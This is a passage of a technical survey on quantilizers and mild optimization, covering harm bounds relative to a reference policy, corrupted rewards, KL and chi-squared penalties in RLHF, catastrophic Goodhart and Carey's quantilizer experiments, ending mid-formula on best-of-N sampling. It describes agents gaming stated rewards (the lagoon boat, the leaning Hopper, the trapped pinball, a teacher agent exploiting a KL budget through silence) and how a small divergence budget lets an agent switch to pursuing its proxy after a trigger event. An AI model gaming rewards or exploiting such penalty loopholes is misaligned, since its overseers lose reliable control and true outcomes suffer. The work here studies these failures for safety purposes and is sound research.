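Here χ²(P‖γ) = Σ P(a)²/γ(a) − 1 measures how far the agent has moved from the reference policy. The first term is the gain the agent can expect because U is partly right. The second is the most an adversary can take away through the part of V that U doesn't explain.

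Suppose r = 0.9 in the example with 1,000 actions. A 0.5-quantilizer is guaranteed to beat γ by at least 0.56σ on average, while a 0.01-quantilizer could do 2.7σ worse than γ. So even a correlation that most people would call excellent supports only gentle optimization. The quantilizer is also no longer the best design. The best quantilizer, with q near 0.3, guarantees a gain of about 0.69σ, but an agent that ignores the bottom half of the actions and weights each of the rest by how far its utility exceeds the midpoint guarantees about 0.79σ.

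The butterfly example falls outside this class, because U and V have a correlation of about −0.87 when the top half of the actions is the bad half. The correlation also doesn't constrain V on actions γ never takes, so the adversary can make V as low as it likes there. In five test environments, Liu and colleagues trained policies against the worst reward in the class. These policies had better worst-case returns than those from an earlier method that optimizes the stated reward with a penalty for deviating from the reference policy.

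### A limited number of corrupted states

A designer may not know how large the errors are but still believe they are rare. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* starts by showing that some such belief is necessary. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1. For any true reward function R, some pattern of corruption makes R and its mirror image 1 − R produce the same observations. An agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds and loses in one whatever it gains in the other. Its worst-case regret (the shortfall from an agent that knew the true reward function) is at least half that of the worst possible agent. For example, a robot whose sensor reports maximum reward in the shower cannot tell whether that reading is wrong or the readings everywhere else are.

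The observed reward can be far from the true reward. In the boat-racing case that the paper cites, an agent circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. Its observed reward was high, but its true reward was zero. If the observed reward were never off by more than some small ε, a maximizer would lose at most 2ε and mildness would be unnecessary.

The paper instead assumes that at most b of the |S| states are corrupt, and that high rewards are common, so that at most a fraction δ of states are worth less than δ. An agent that settles at random in a state with observed reward of at least δ then has many candidates. With δ = 1 − √(b/|S|), its long-run regret per step is at most

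$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{b/|S|}\right)^2.$$

With 10 corrupt states among 10,000, δ is about 0.968. At least 316 states qualify, no more than 10 of them are corrupt, and the regret is at most about 0.06.

The paper also considers an agent that reasons about the corruption, treating observed reward only as evidence and maximizing its estimate of the true reward. Under the same assumptions, this agent's worst-case regret can still be close to 1. This is because it comes to prefer one particular state, and that state is nearly worthless in some world that would produce the same observations.

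The guarantee relies heavily on the assumption that high rewards are common. One experiment used a grid of 25 tiles with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and either one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. With four goals, a standard learning agent averaged a true reward of about 0.01, and a quantilizing agent with δ = 0.8 averaged 0.77. With one goal, the quantilizing agent averaged only 0.05. The guarantee also relies on the fixed scale of rewards. If one corrupt state could be arbitrarily bad, limiting the number of corrupt states would not limit the damage.

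### Costs that a learner could detect

Some errors in the reward can be detected. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the true reward is smooth, meaning that it never differs between two states by more than the distance between them. They also assume that corrupt states break this rule more badly than any uncorrupted state does. Their algorithm marks states as corrupt one at a time, starting with those that break the rule most badly, until the remaining states satisfy it. The agent then assigns each corrupt state the lowest reward that smoothness allows.

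On one small grid, two corners displayed a reward of 11 when their true reward was 6. An agent trained on the displayed reward went straight to a corner and collected a total true reward of 48. The agent with the detector collected 64, the same as an agent trained on the true reward, though it needed about 1.8 times as many episodes. An agent with the detector doesn't need to randomize, because it knows which states to distrust. But the detector finds nothing if hidden harm grows steadily with the stated reward instead of spiking, because every state then looks consistent with its neighbors.

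A commenter on Taylor's original post about the harm guarantee proposed a more general restriction. Satisfying the bound for every possible cost function seems intractable, but an agent could be trained against the cost functions that a learning algorithm can represent and find efficiently. Designers would train the quantilizer and an adversarial cost function together. Alternatively, a second system could bet, at fixed odds, on whether an action came from the agent or from γ. If it can't make money, the agent is not taking any kind of action the system can recognize much more often than γ does.

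This relaxes the ratio bound, which no longer has to hold for each action separately. Suppose the learner in the example can distinguish only blocks of a hundred actions, such as 901 to 1,000. An agent that always takes action 1,000 puts all its probability on a block that γ picks a tenth of the time, so its multiple is 10. It has the same guarantee as a 0.1-quantilizer against the costs the learner can represent, and a stated utility of 1,000 instead of 950.5. But it has almost no protection against a harm that only action 1,000 causes. The proposal relies on the learner being able to detect dangerous differences between actions, which is least certain when the system searches for plans more cleverly than the learner does.

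### Cutting off the top of the distribution

A quantilizer still sometimes takes the highest-scoring actions, where errors in U seem most likely. The LessWrong question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* asks why an agent shouldn't draw only from between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or always take the 99th-percentile action.

If the adversary can put the harm anywhere, excluding the top 1 percent of actions makes the guarantee worse. In the example with k = 10, drawing from actions 901 to 990 lowers the average stated utility from 950.5 to 945.5 and raises the cap on the ratio from 10 to about 11.1, because the same probability is spread over fewer actions. The guaranteed true utility falls from 850.5 to about 834. But if the designers know that all the hidden harm lies in the top 1 percent, the trimmed agent avoids it and has a guaranteed true utility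 of 945.5.

Gillen shows how knowledge of this kind can enter the game. The agent has a probability distribution φ over what the true utility might be, and the designers know how well φ performs on ordinary behavior:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\gamma}\bigl[-\log \varphi(V(a)\mid a)\bigr]\le B.$$

This means that, on average, φ gives reasonable probability to the true value. The adversary therefore has less room to choose a true utility far below the estimate where φ is narrow than where it is wide. If the estimates get noisier toward the top of the ranking, the adversary concentrates its damage there, and in Gillen's simulations the best distribution sometimes leaves out the upper end.

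According to one answer to the LessWrong question, if U is the true utility plus heavy-tailed noise, and the designers know the distributions of both, they can calculate which percentile has the highest expected true utility and always take the action at that percentile, with no reason to randomize. However, small mistakes about the distributions can change the best percentile considerably. Another answer points out that trimming suits a task such as stacking blocks, where a 99th-percentile action is good enough, but not one such as curing cancer, where success requires something people hardly ever do. Stringing together many 99th-percentile actions doesn't solve this, since the sequence can be far more unusual than any step in it.

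### Declining to act

Taylor also considered an agent that may do nothing, which she counted as worth zero. The agent chooses a probability α of acting as well as a distribution P, and solves

$$\max_{\alpha\in[0,1],\,P}\ \alpha\,\min_{V}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}[V(a)],$$

where V ranges over the true utilities whose average absolute distance from U under γ is at most k. Since α only multiplies the guarantee, hesitating by half never helps. The agent acts as the best quantilizer if that quantilizer's guaranteed utility is positive, and otherwise it does nothing. In the example, it acts as long as k is below 500.5. With q fixed at 0.01 it would stop much sooner, at a k of just under 10.

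Liaw and Plaut study the same option for an agent that meets a new situation each round. The agent can follow an existing policy or abstain. If it abstains, it receives zero reward and learns nothing. They assume that gains are at most 1 but losses are unbounded, because a single action can be catastrophic but seldom does unlimited good. They also assume that the policy works in familiar situations and that its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from them.

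Their results show that caution is necessary and sometimes not enough. If situations can be so unfamiliar that their average distance is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If all T rounds happen at distance T, the policy might earn 1 each time or lose LT − 1, and the agent can't find out which without trying it. An agent that never tries may miss a total gain of T, while one that tries even once may lose LT − 1, so regret can grow in proportion to T either way.

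Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and only where the evidence so far doesn't show that acting is harmful. Its average regret per round falls toward zero for any fixed distribution of situations, but the regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Taylor's model and this one both assume that inaction is safe, which isn't true for a self-driving car in the fast lane of a motorway.

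## Where the reference policy comes from and how distance from it is measured

The harm bound assumes that designers have a reference policy γ that is safe to draw actions from. It measures the agent's distance from γ by the largest ratio P(a)/γ(a). Designers may struggle to find such a policy, and developers who already keep AI systems close to a reference policy mostly use a different distance measure, which allows far larger ratios.

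### A distribution that is safe and contains solutions

Taylor and colleagues called the choice of γ the main problem with quantilizers. γ must be chosen so that a random action from its top 1 percent probably solves the task, while a random action from γ as a whole is safe. Both are hard to achieve at once when the task is difficult. Suppose the task is to find a treatment for Parkinson's disease. If γ covers what laboratory staff do on an ordinary day, it is fairly safe, but perhaps one draw in a billion leads to a treatment, and a 0.01-quantilizer raises that to at most one in ten million. Setting q to one in a billion would make success likely, but the harm bound would then be a billion times γ's expected harm. If γ covers ambitious research plans instead, its top 1 percent may well contain both a treatment and unsafe plans, such as filling the countryside with robotic laboratories.

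Designers also need to know how often γ causes rare disasters. A short trial of γ will probably miss them, so the trial has to be long enough that it may cause some. If designers want a 0.01-quantilizer to cause a disaster at most once in a million decisions, the disaster rate of γ must be at most one in a hundred million. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 million decisions without a disaster. If γ is an untested machine policy whose true rate is one in a million, a trial of that length would cause about 300 disasters.

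Human behavior is attractive as a reference policy because people have already seen its results on a large scale. A million professionals who each make ten decisions of some kind a day make 300 million of them in a month. This argument works well for familiar kinds of decisions but is weaker where a machine's circumstances differ from a person's. For example, a stock trader's record is little guide to what happens when a thousand copies of a system place that trader's usual order in the same second.

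Human behavior may also be too predictable to give a quantilizer much choice. If an accurate model of a particular person gives 99.9 percent probability to one action, a 0.01-quantilizer takes that action at least 90 percent of the time, whatever U is. Designers could widen γ to include all the plans the person might have thought of, but the person's track record covers only the plans they carried out, and they may have had good reasons to reject the others.

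A generative model, such as a language model trained on human text, is a practical source of varied but humanlike actions. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer, but doubts that this is worth the extra computation. The post argues that the quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. This is compatible with the harm bound, which only limits how much more dangerous the quantilizer can be.

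Prinster and colleagues are less strict about the choice of γ. Their method accepts any existing policy whose risk is within the user's tolerance, such as an earlier deployed system or a standard default, and a user who knows little can set a loose tolerance. But a tolerance is of little use for a hidden cost, because nobody is recording that cost.

### What a KL penalty permits

Developers of chat models keep them close to a reference policy during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model γ that imitates text, and train it to score highly on a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people will prefer. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they subtract a penalty for moving away from γ:

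$$\max_P\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}[U(a)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\gamma),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\gamma)=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{\gamma(a)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio P(a)/γ(a) over the agent's own actions, in units called nats. It is zero if the agent copies γ, and infinite if the agent ever does something γ never does. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows, the best policy under this penalty is

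$$P^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\gamma(a)\,e^{U(a)/\lambda},$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This agent randomizes, unlike one that gets a bonus for choosing a single action likely under γ. But the ratio P\*(a)/γ(a) grows exponentially with U. If stated utilities lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.1, the ratio can reach about 22,000. If U has no upper limit, neither does the ratio.

In the example with 1,000 equally likely actions, whose stated utilities equal their numbers, a penalty with λ = 10 gives action 1,000 a probability of 0.095, which is 95 times its probability under γ. The agent's expected stated utility is 990.5. A quantilizer with the same cap on the ratio scores 995.2, so the penalty seems to work like a quantilizer, only slightly less well. But if a loophole raises action 1,000's score to 2,000, the penalized agent takes that action almost every time, because the penalty for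 doing so is only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, or 69 units of utility, and the gain is about a thousand units. The quantilizer still takes it about a tenth of the time.

Replacing the penalty with a strict limit on KL does not solve the problem. Suppose an event E has a probability of 10⁻¹² under γ, and the agent raises it to 1 percent while leaving everything else in proportion. The divergence is

$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-12}}+0.99\,\ln 0.99\;\approx\;0.22\text{ nats},$$

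yet E is now 10¹⁰ times as likely as under γ. A 0.01-quantilizer can have a KL divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, about twenty times as much, although it never makes anything more than a hundred times as likely. The logarithm explains the difference. If E were a trillion times rarer still, 0.22 nats would allow the agent to give it a probability of about 0.45 percent instead of 1 percent, so γ's near-total avoidance of an action offers little protection.

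Prinster and colleagues note that a cap on the ratio implies a limit on KL and on related divergences. The table shows that a limit on these divergences does not imply a cap on the ratio. The table also includes the chi-squared distance from the earlier guarantee for correlated utilities, and total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and γ give to any event. Each limit is just loose enough to allow a 0.01-quantilizer. The event E again has a probability of 10⁻¹² under γ and now causes 10¹² units of harm, so γ's expected harm is 1.

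| Measure of distance | Limit | Highest probability of E | Highest expected harm from E | Costs for which the limit bounds harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 100 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 | any c ≥ 0 with a finite average under γ |
| Chi-squared | 99 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁷ | finite variance under γ |
| KL | 4.6 nats | 0.18 | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | extreme values at least exponentially rare under γ |
| Total variation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9.9 × 10¹¹ | a known maximum |

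Total variation is the worst of the four because it ignores ratios. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proved that when an agent maximizes a utility function U under a limit on total variation, only U-optimal actions become more likely than they are under γ. If extreme optimization is the danger, the agent therefore uses all of its permitted deviation from γ for extreme optimization, even when γ is perfectly safe. They preferred KL because limiting it at least rules out actions that are impossible under γ.

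### Heavy-tailed errors in the stated utility

An agent has reason to exploit a large ratio only if some rare action has a very high stated utility. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when errors in U give rare actions such high utility. They wrote U = V + X, where X is the error, and distinguished light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones, for which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a standard example of a heavy-tailed quantity.

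If U is heavy-tailed under γ, an agent can push its expected stated utility as high as it likes while its KL divergence stays as close to zero as it likes. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above it to s/t, for some fixed s. This adds at least about s to the average, because every such score exceeds t. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{s}{t}\,\ln\frac{s/t}{\gamma(U>t)},$$

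which shrinks to zero as t grows. Suppose scores above t have probability t⁻³ under γ. Raising the chance of a score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the average and costs 0.0003 nats. With a threshold of a billion, the agent makes the same gain for less than a millionth of a nat.

If the heavy tail comes from X and V is light-tailed, expected true utility stays near the reference policy's throughout. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also proved that if X and V are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises expected true utility without limit.

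The error must be independent of V, as one of their counterexamples shows. Let V follow a standard normal distribution, and let the error be normal with mean zero and a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V. But the highest values of U come almost entirely from actions with V between −1 and 1, because only those actions have error that can raise U above V. As the threshold for U rises, average V among the actions above it levels off at about 1 instead of growing without limit.

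The ratio bound doesn't remove this difficulty. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that draws from γ only among actions with U above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of V and their tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, the average V of those actions falls back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. For a quantilizer with a very small q, the harm guarantee therefore still holds, but it allows a very large multiple of the reference policy's expected harm, and the agent gains almost no true utility over that policy.

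Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normal, and therefore light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched directly for inputs with very high reward. The best one had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the chat model. An agent that produced it 1 percent of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03, far less than it could gain with the same divergence by favoring ordinary high-scoring responses.

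So the agent would have had no reason to exploit that input, although a limit of 14 nats would have allowed a ratio of about 10⁵⁸⁰. The shape of the reward protected these systems, and reward models built since 2024 may differ. Kwa and colleagues also cited earlier experiments in which true reward fell under heavy optimization, and they suspect that the errors there were light-tailed but related to V. Designers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but an agent that trades stocks under such a cap has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

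### Chi-squared distance

Chi-squared distance averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so very large ratios count for much more. In the 1 percent example, the KL divergence was 0.22 nats but the chi-squared distance is 10⁸. It bounds expected harm through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[c]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]+\sigma_c\sqrt{\chi^2(P\,\|\,\gamma)},$$

where σ_c is the standard deviation of the hidden cost under γ. This gives a guarantee only if σ_c is finite, and a useful one only if designers have some idea of its size. Knowing the average cost is not enough. Take a disaster with probability g under γ and harm 1/g, so that γ's expected harm is always 1. With a chi-squared limit of 99, the agent's expected harm can reach about √(99/g), which grows without limit as the disaster becomes rarer and more severe. The ratio bound keeps it at 100.

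Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connected chi-squared distance to errors in the reward. They introduced the assumption that Liu and colleagues later used, that U and V have a correlation r > 0 under γ. For a single decision, and in the same notation, their guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[V]-\mathbb{E}_\gamma[V]\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_P[\tilde U]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(P\,\|\,\gamma)}\right).$$

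With r = 0.9 in the thousand-action example, this bound guarantees a gain of 0.48σ over γ for a 0.5-quantilizer, and the 2026 bound guarantees 0.56σ. A 0.01-quantilizer could lose up to 2.9σ under this bound and up to 2.7σ under the 2026 bound. The 2026 bound is tighter, but both support optimizing gently.

To measure distance, Laidlaw and colleagues also compared occupancy measures instead of the action probabilities used in RLHF. An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. In a simulator of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than γ at each step looked close to γ by its actions, but over time patients' glucose went far outside the healthy range. Their theory shows that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a general guarantee about true reward.

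The penalties were tested in traffic control, a pandemic, diabetes care, RLHF and a small grid world. In each setting, the stated reward was correlated with the true reward under the reference policy γ, but optimizing it without a penalty led to a lower true reward than γ achieved. In the diabetes simulator, the true reward was −72.6 thousand for γ and −599 thousand for the policy trained without a penalty. With a KL penalty on actions it was −73.4 thousand, no better than γ. It rose to −48.9 thousand with a KL penalty on occupancy and −47.6 thousand with a chi-squared penalty on occupancy, close to the −43.4 thousand of a policy trained on the true reward.

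Most of the improvement there came from comparing occupancy, and little from replacing KL with chi-squared. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty gave the best result. In RLHF, where the two ways of comparing policies coincide, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, against 16.37 for γ, and the KL runs varied by more than the difference between KL and chi-squared. Each result uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. As Liu and colleagues point out, developers can't choose the strength this way if they don't know the true reward.

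The occupancy ratio also can't be calculated exactly, so both teams trained a network to estimate it by distinguishing the agent's behavior from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method had trained this network too little, and that the method's policies still visited states and actions γ never visited. More training made such visits much rarer. They also proved that, apart from a fixed term, the estimate's average error under γ shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that part of the error takes about sixteen times as much data. But an average can hide errors in the ratios that matter most. Missing an event whose probability rose from 10⁻¹² to 1 percent adds only about 0.01 to the average error. Liu and colleagues list rare and unseen behavior as an open problem.

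A language model can compute the probability of any text it might produce, so the probability of a single response doesn't have to be estimated. Prinster and colleagues use this to limit ratios directly. Their agent draws a response a from the optimized policy π and keeps it with probability min(1, βγ(a)/π(a)). Otherwise it discards the response and draws again. If π is far from γ, the agent discards many responses, and drawing candidates from γ instead becomes quicker.

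### Learned copies of a trusted policy

These comparisons are reassuring only if γ is trustworthy. When γ is a learned imitation, the track record belongs to the people it imitates, whose actual behavior we call τ. Training on examples makes KL(τ‖γ) small. This penalizes the imitator for giving low probability to things people do, but barely penalizes it for giving a little probability to things they never do. If γ gives probability 1 in 10,000 to something people never do, KL(τ‖γ) rises by only 0.0001 nats, but a 0.01-quantilizer built on γ may do it 1 percent of the time.

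Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. The agent's policy P and the people's policy τ can both be close to the imitator γ while KL(P‖τ) is infinite. Caps on probability ratios can be multiplied together. If γ(a) ≤ Mτ(a) and P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a, then P(a) ≤ (M/q)τ(a). But ordinary training does not guarantee any finite M.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computable model of human behavior and gives more weight to models that take fewer bits to write as a program. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as a simple kind of news item. For each model of how people behave, there is a second model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts near-perfect pursuit of U. Both fit the past equally well, so no amount of past data can separate them. The second program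 is longer by at most

$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K\bigl(v\,\gamma(h)\bigr)+d$$

bits. Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, v is a target just below the best achievable utility, γ(h) is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a small constant for the planning code. The imitator must therefore give at least a fraction 2^−Δ of its belief to the switch. An agent can wait for E and then pursue U almost perfectly, at a total KL cost of at most Δ bits.

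If Δ is 20, the imitator may give the switch a probability of one in a million, yet a limit of 20 bits (about 14 nats) lets the agent make it with certainty. A 0.01-quantilizer would make it with probability at most 1 in 10,000, which is much better, but people would never make it. More training data hardly helps. The simplest unprecedented events stop being unprecedented as they appear in the data, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

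No real system is an ideal imitator, so an experiment tested for the same pattern in Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral played the student and also served as γ. The agent had a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget.

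With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can make certain any pattern that γ produces in about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations features a teacher who keeps answering with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silences were at least as frequent although the divergence per token was lower, so developers who track divergence per token may miss the change. The experiment supports the claim that a small divergence budget is enough for an agent to push an imitator into simple behavior people would not show. It did not test whether near-optimal behavior is generally simple, which the theorem also relies on.

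The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps every model of the person that is still reasonably plausible, and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of those models. Suppose one model gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The cautious imitator uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0. These sum to 0.9, and with the remaining probability of 0.1 it asks a person for help. As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator's probability γ(a) is at most the person's probability τ(a) for every action. Any KL limit relative to γ therefore also holds relative to τ. So does the ratio bound, because P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q implies P(a) ≤ τ(a)/q.

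The imitator asks for help less and less as it learns, and the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all time, is finite. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. A natural approximation is to train several networks and use the lowest probability among them. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks may overlook the same explanation of the data. They also accept that staying this close to human behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

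## How useful an agent with bounded harm can be

An agent that stays close to its reference policy γ is unlikely to succeed at tasks where γ nearly always fails. Its usefulness is the expected stated utility it gains over γ, $\mathbb{E}_P[U]-\mathbb{E}_\gamma[U]$, or, for a pass-or-fail task, how much more often it succeeds than γ.

### The price of succeeding at a hard task

The ratio bound limits good events as strictly as bad ones. Let E be the set of actions that accomplish the task, p the reference policy's probability of taking one of them, and s the agent's. Adding up P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q over the actions in E gives

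$$s\;\le\;\frac{p}{q},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac1q\;\ge\;\frac{s}{p}.$$

If γ succeeds once in a million tries and the designers want a 90 percent chance of success, they have to allow a harm multiplier of at least 0.9/10⁻⁶ = 900,000. This minimum applies to every agent that satisfies the harm bound, and a quantilizer with q = p/s meets it exactly.

Whether 900,000 is too much depends on how rare disasters are compared with successes. If γ causes a disaster once in a trillion actions, the agent's probability of causing one is at most 9 in 10 million. If γ causes one in ten million actions, the limit is 9 percent. In general, this limit is s times the ratio of the reference policy's disaster rate to its success rate. A hard task is therefore safe to hand over only if ordinary attempts at it end in disaster far less often than they succeed.

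Suppose people keep trying until they succeed, with probability p of success on each attempt. They need 1/p attempts on average, so their expected total harm is 1/p times that of one attempt. A quantilizer with q = p succeeds on its first action, but its expected harm can be as high as that total in the worst case, and no higher.

The conflict is much milder when ordinary actions are mediocre instead of useless. In the example with 1,000 equally likely actions, γ averages 500.5 and the best action scores 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer averages 950.5, about 90 percent of the possible gain over γ, with a multiplier of 10.

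On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes quantilizing in terms of outcomes, compared with what would happen if the agent did nothing, and treats it as a defense against an adversary who can make any improbable outcome terrible. He objects that such an agent avoids narrowing down the future too much, even toward something very good, so its policies will fall short if good long-run outcomes are very improbable by default. An agent that quantilizes over human actions has no aversion to such outcomes, but capping their probability at p/q has much the same effect, as it does for the Parkinson's treatment that ordinary laboratory work almost never finds. So a quantilizer with a moderate q suits tasks that people already accomplish now and then.

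### Choosing q

As q falls from 1 toward 0, the quantilizer's stated utility rises and its harm guarantee weakens. Designers who know that γ's expected hidden cost is at most k can choose the q with the highest guaranteed true utility. With m as the threshold utility of the quantilizer's top fraction, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_q}[U]-\frac{k}{q}\;=\;m+\frac1q\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_\gamma\bigl[\max(U-m,\,0)\bigr]-k\Bigr).$$

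The expectation on the right is the average amount by which γ's actions exceed the threshold, counting those below it as zero. The best q makes this average equal k, and the guaranteed true utility is then m. In the thousand-action example with k = 10, the best q was about 0.14 because γ's actions exceed 859 about 14 percent of the time, by about 71 on average, and 0.14 × 71 is about 10.

Plain imitation (q = 1) is best when γ's average stated utility exceeds that of its worst action by no more than k, because lowering q would then raise the harm bound k/q by at least as much as it raised expected stated utility. If k is above zero and U has a maximum, the guarantee becomes useless as q approaches zero, because k/q grows without limit while U cannot.

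Suppose success at a pass-or-fail task is worth B and failure is worth nothing. If an ordinary action succeeds with probability p and has expected hidden harm k, the best expected value a quantilizer can guarantee is B − k/p, provided this is positive. When p is one in a million, success must be worth more than a million times k. If it is worth less, the best quantilizer only imitates ordinary behavior, and doing nothing has a better guarantee than any quantilizer.

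All of this requires knowing k, which designers can't observe. Gillen argues in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* that q should instead depend on how well the agent's estimate of the true utility performs on ordinary behavior. Designers can measure this by holding back some labeled examples during training and testing the estimate on them. The prediction error then takes the place of the hidden cost. If the error, shifted to be nonnegative, averages at most B under γ, it averages at most B/q under the agent. The agent picks the policy with the best worst-case true utility consistent with that bound. In Gillen's toy examples, the effective q ranged from 0.63 down to 0.02, and the agent optimized harder where the estimate was more reliable.

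This is an improvement on picking q by hand, but usable bounds can be loose. Gillen cites a bound that allows about 16 percent error for a classifier of handwritten digits whose true error is estimated at 1.8 percent. An agent relying on such a bound optimizes less than its knowledge would justify. Gillen also concedes that strong optimization would require very high certainty about what people value, and that designers will be tempted to bypass the limit. Another limitation is that the labels cover only outcomes people can evaluate. A commenter on the post says that almost any way of restraining an agent, including a KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem. Proving optimality is therefore easy, but it is harder to determine which worst-case problem matches the mistakes designers really make.

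### A maximizer with few bits of choice

One objection to quantilizers is that they are still ordinary maximizers, limited to log₂(1/q) bits of choice. A 0.01-quantilizer has about 6.6 bits, and a multiplier (1/q) of 900,000 corresponds to just under 20.

If someone draws a long numbered list of actions from γ, about one entry in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q. A maximizer that can name any of the first k/q entries, for a small constant k, will almost certainly find one of these. Naming it takes log₂(1/q) bits plus a small constant, and the maximizer does at least as well as a typical draw by the quantilizer. Conversely, if γ gives every strategy that n bits can describe a probability of at least 2^−(n+c), for some small constant c, then a quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) takes only strategies at least as good as the best n-bit one. If both steps hold, quantilizing seems to add little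 to the older idea of containing an AI by restricting its output, an idea MIRI's researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

The second step needs a reference policy that favors actions with short descriptions, and human behavior does not favor them. "Start this program and give it full access to the network" is a short description of something people almost never do, so a quantilizer over human actions would almost never do it either.

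The equivalence also holds only for the stated utility. A maximizer choosing from a fixed list picks the same action every time, so an adversary can put all the harm on that action. If the list is a fresh random sample from γ each time, the harm bound holds again, and the maximizer is a practical approximation of a quantilizer. Still, the objection is right that a small number of bits does not by itself prevent harm. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one action in a million, so if one in a million of γ's actions is catastrophic and scores best on U, the agent can find it.

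### Quantilizers trained on human games

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three simulated tasks, each with a stated reward that differed from the true one. The demonstrations came from people playing the games.

- In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line quickly, but the stated reward was how far right it was. Carey used 901 recorded attempts.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should hop far without falling, and the stated reward was its average forward lean. There were 3,835 attempts.
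- In Video Pinball, the stated reward was the game's score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. There were 380 games.

Each quantilizer was a neural network that imitated only the top fraction q of the attempts, ranked by stated reward, where q was 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01. Over five training runs, Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the attempts and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the stated reward.

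The maximizers gamed all three tasks. In Mountain Car, the car stayed on the right-hand hill; in Hopper, the robot leaned forward and fell over; and in Pinball, the player trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Pinball, and only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper did clearly better. The paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but its results fully support this only for the comparison with maximizers.

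Hopper may have gone well because people who leaned forward more also tended to hop better, so ranking by lean selected good attempts. It also had the most data. The top 1 percent of its 3,835 attempts is about 38, but the top 1 percent of 380 pinball games is only about four, which gives a network very little to learn from. When an agent has to learn from recorded behavior, a small q reduces the data it can use as well as its safety.

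### Best-of-N sampling

Developers of language models now routinely use something close to a quantilizer. In best-of-N sampling, a model draws N responses from γ, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This takes more computation per answer but no further training of the model.

If u is a response's rank under γ, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the winner among N draws has the density

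$$N\,u^{N-1},$$

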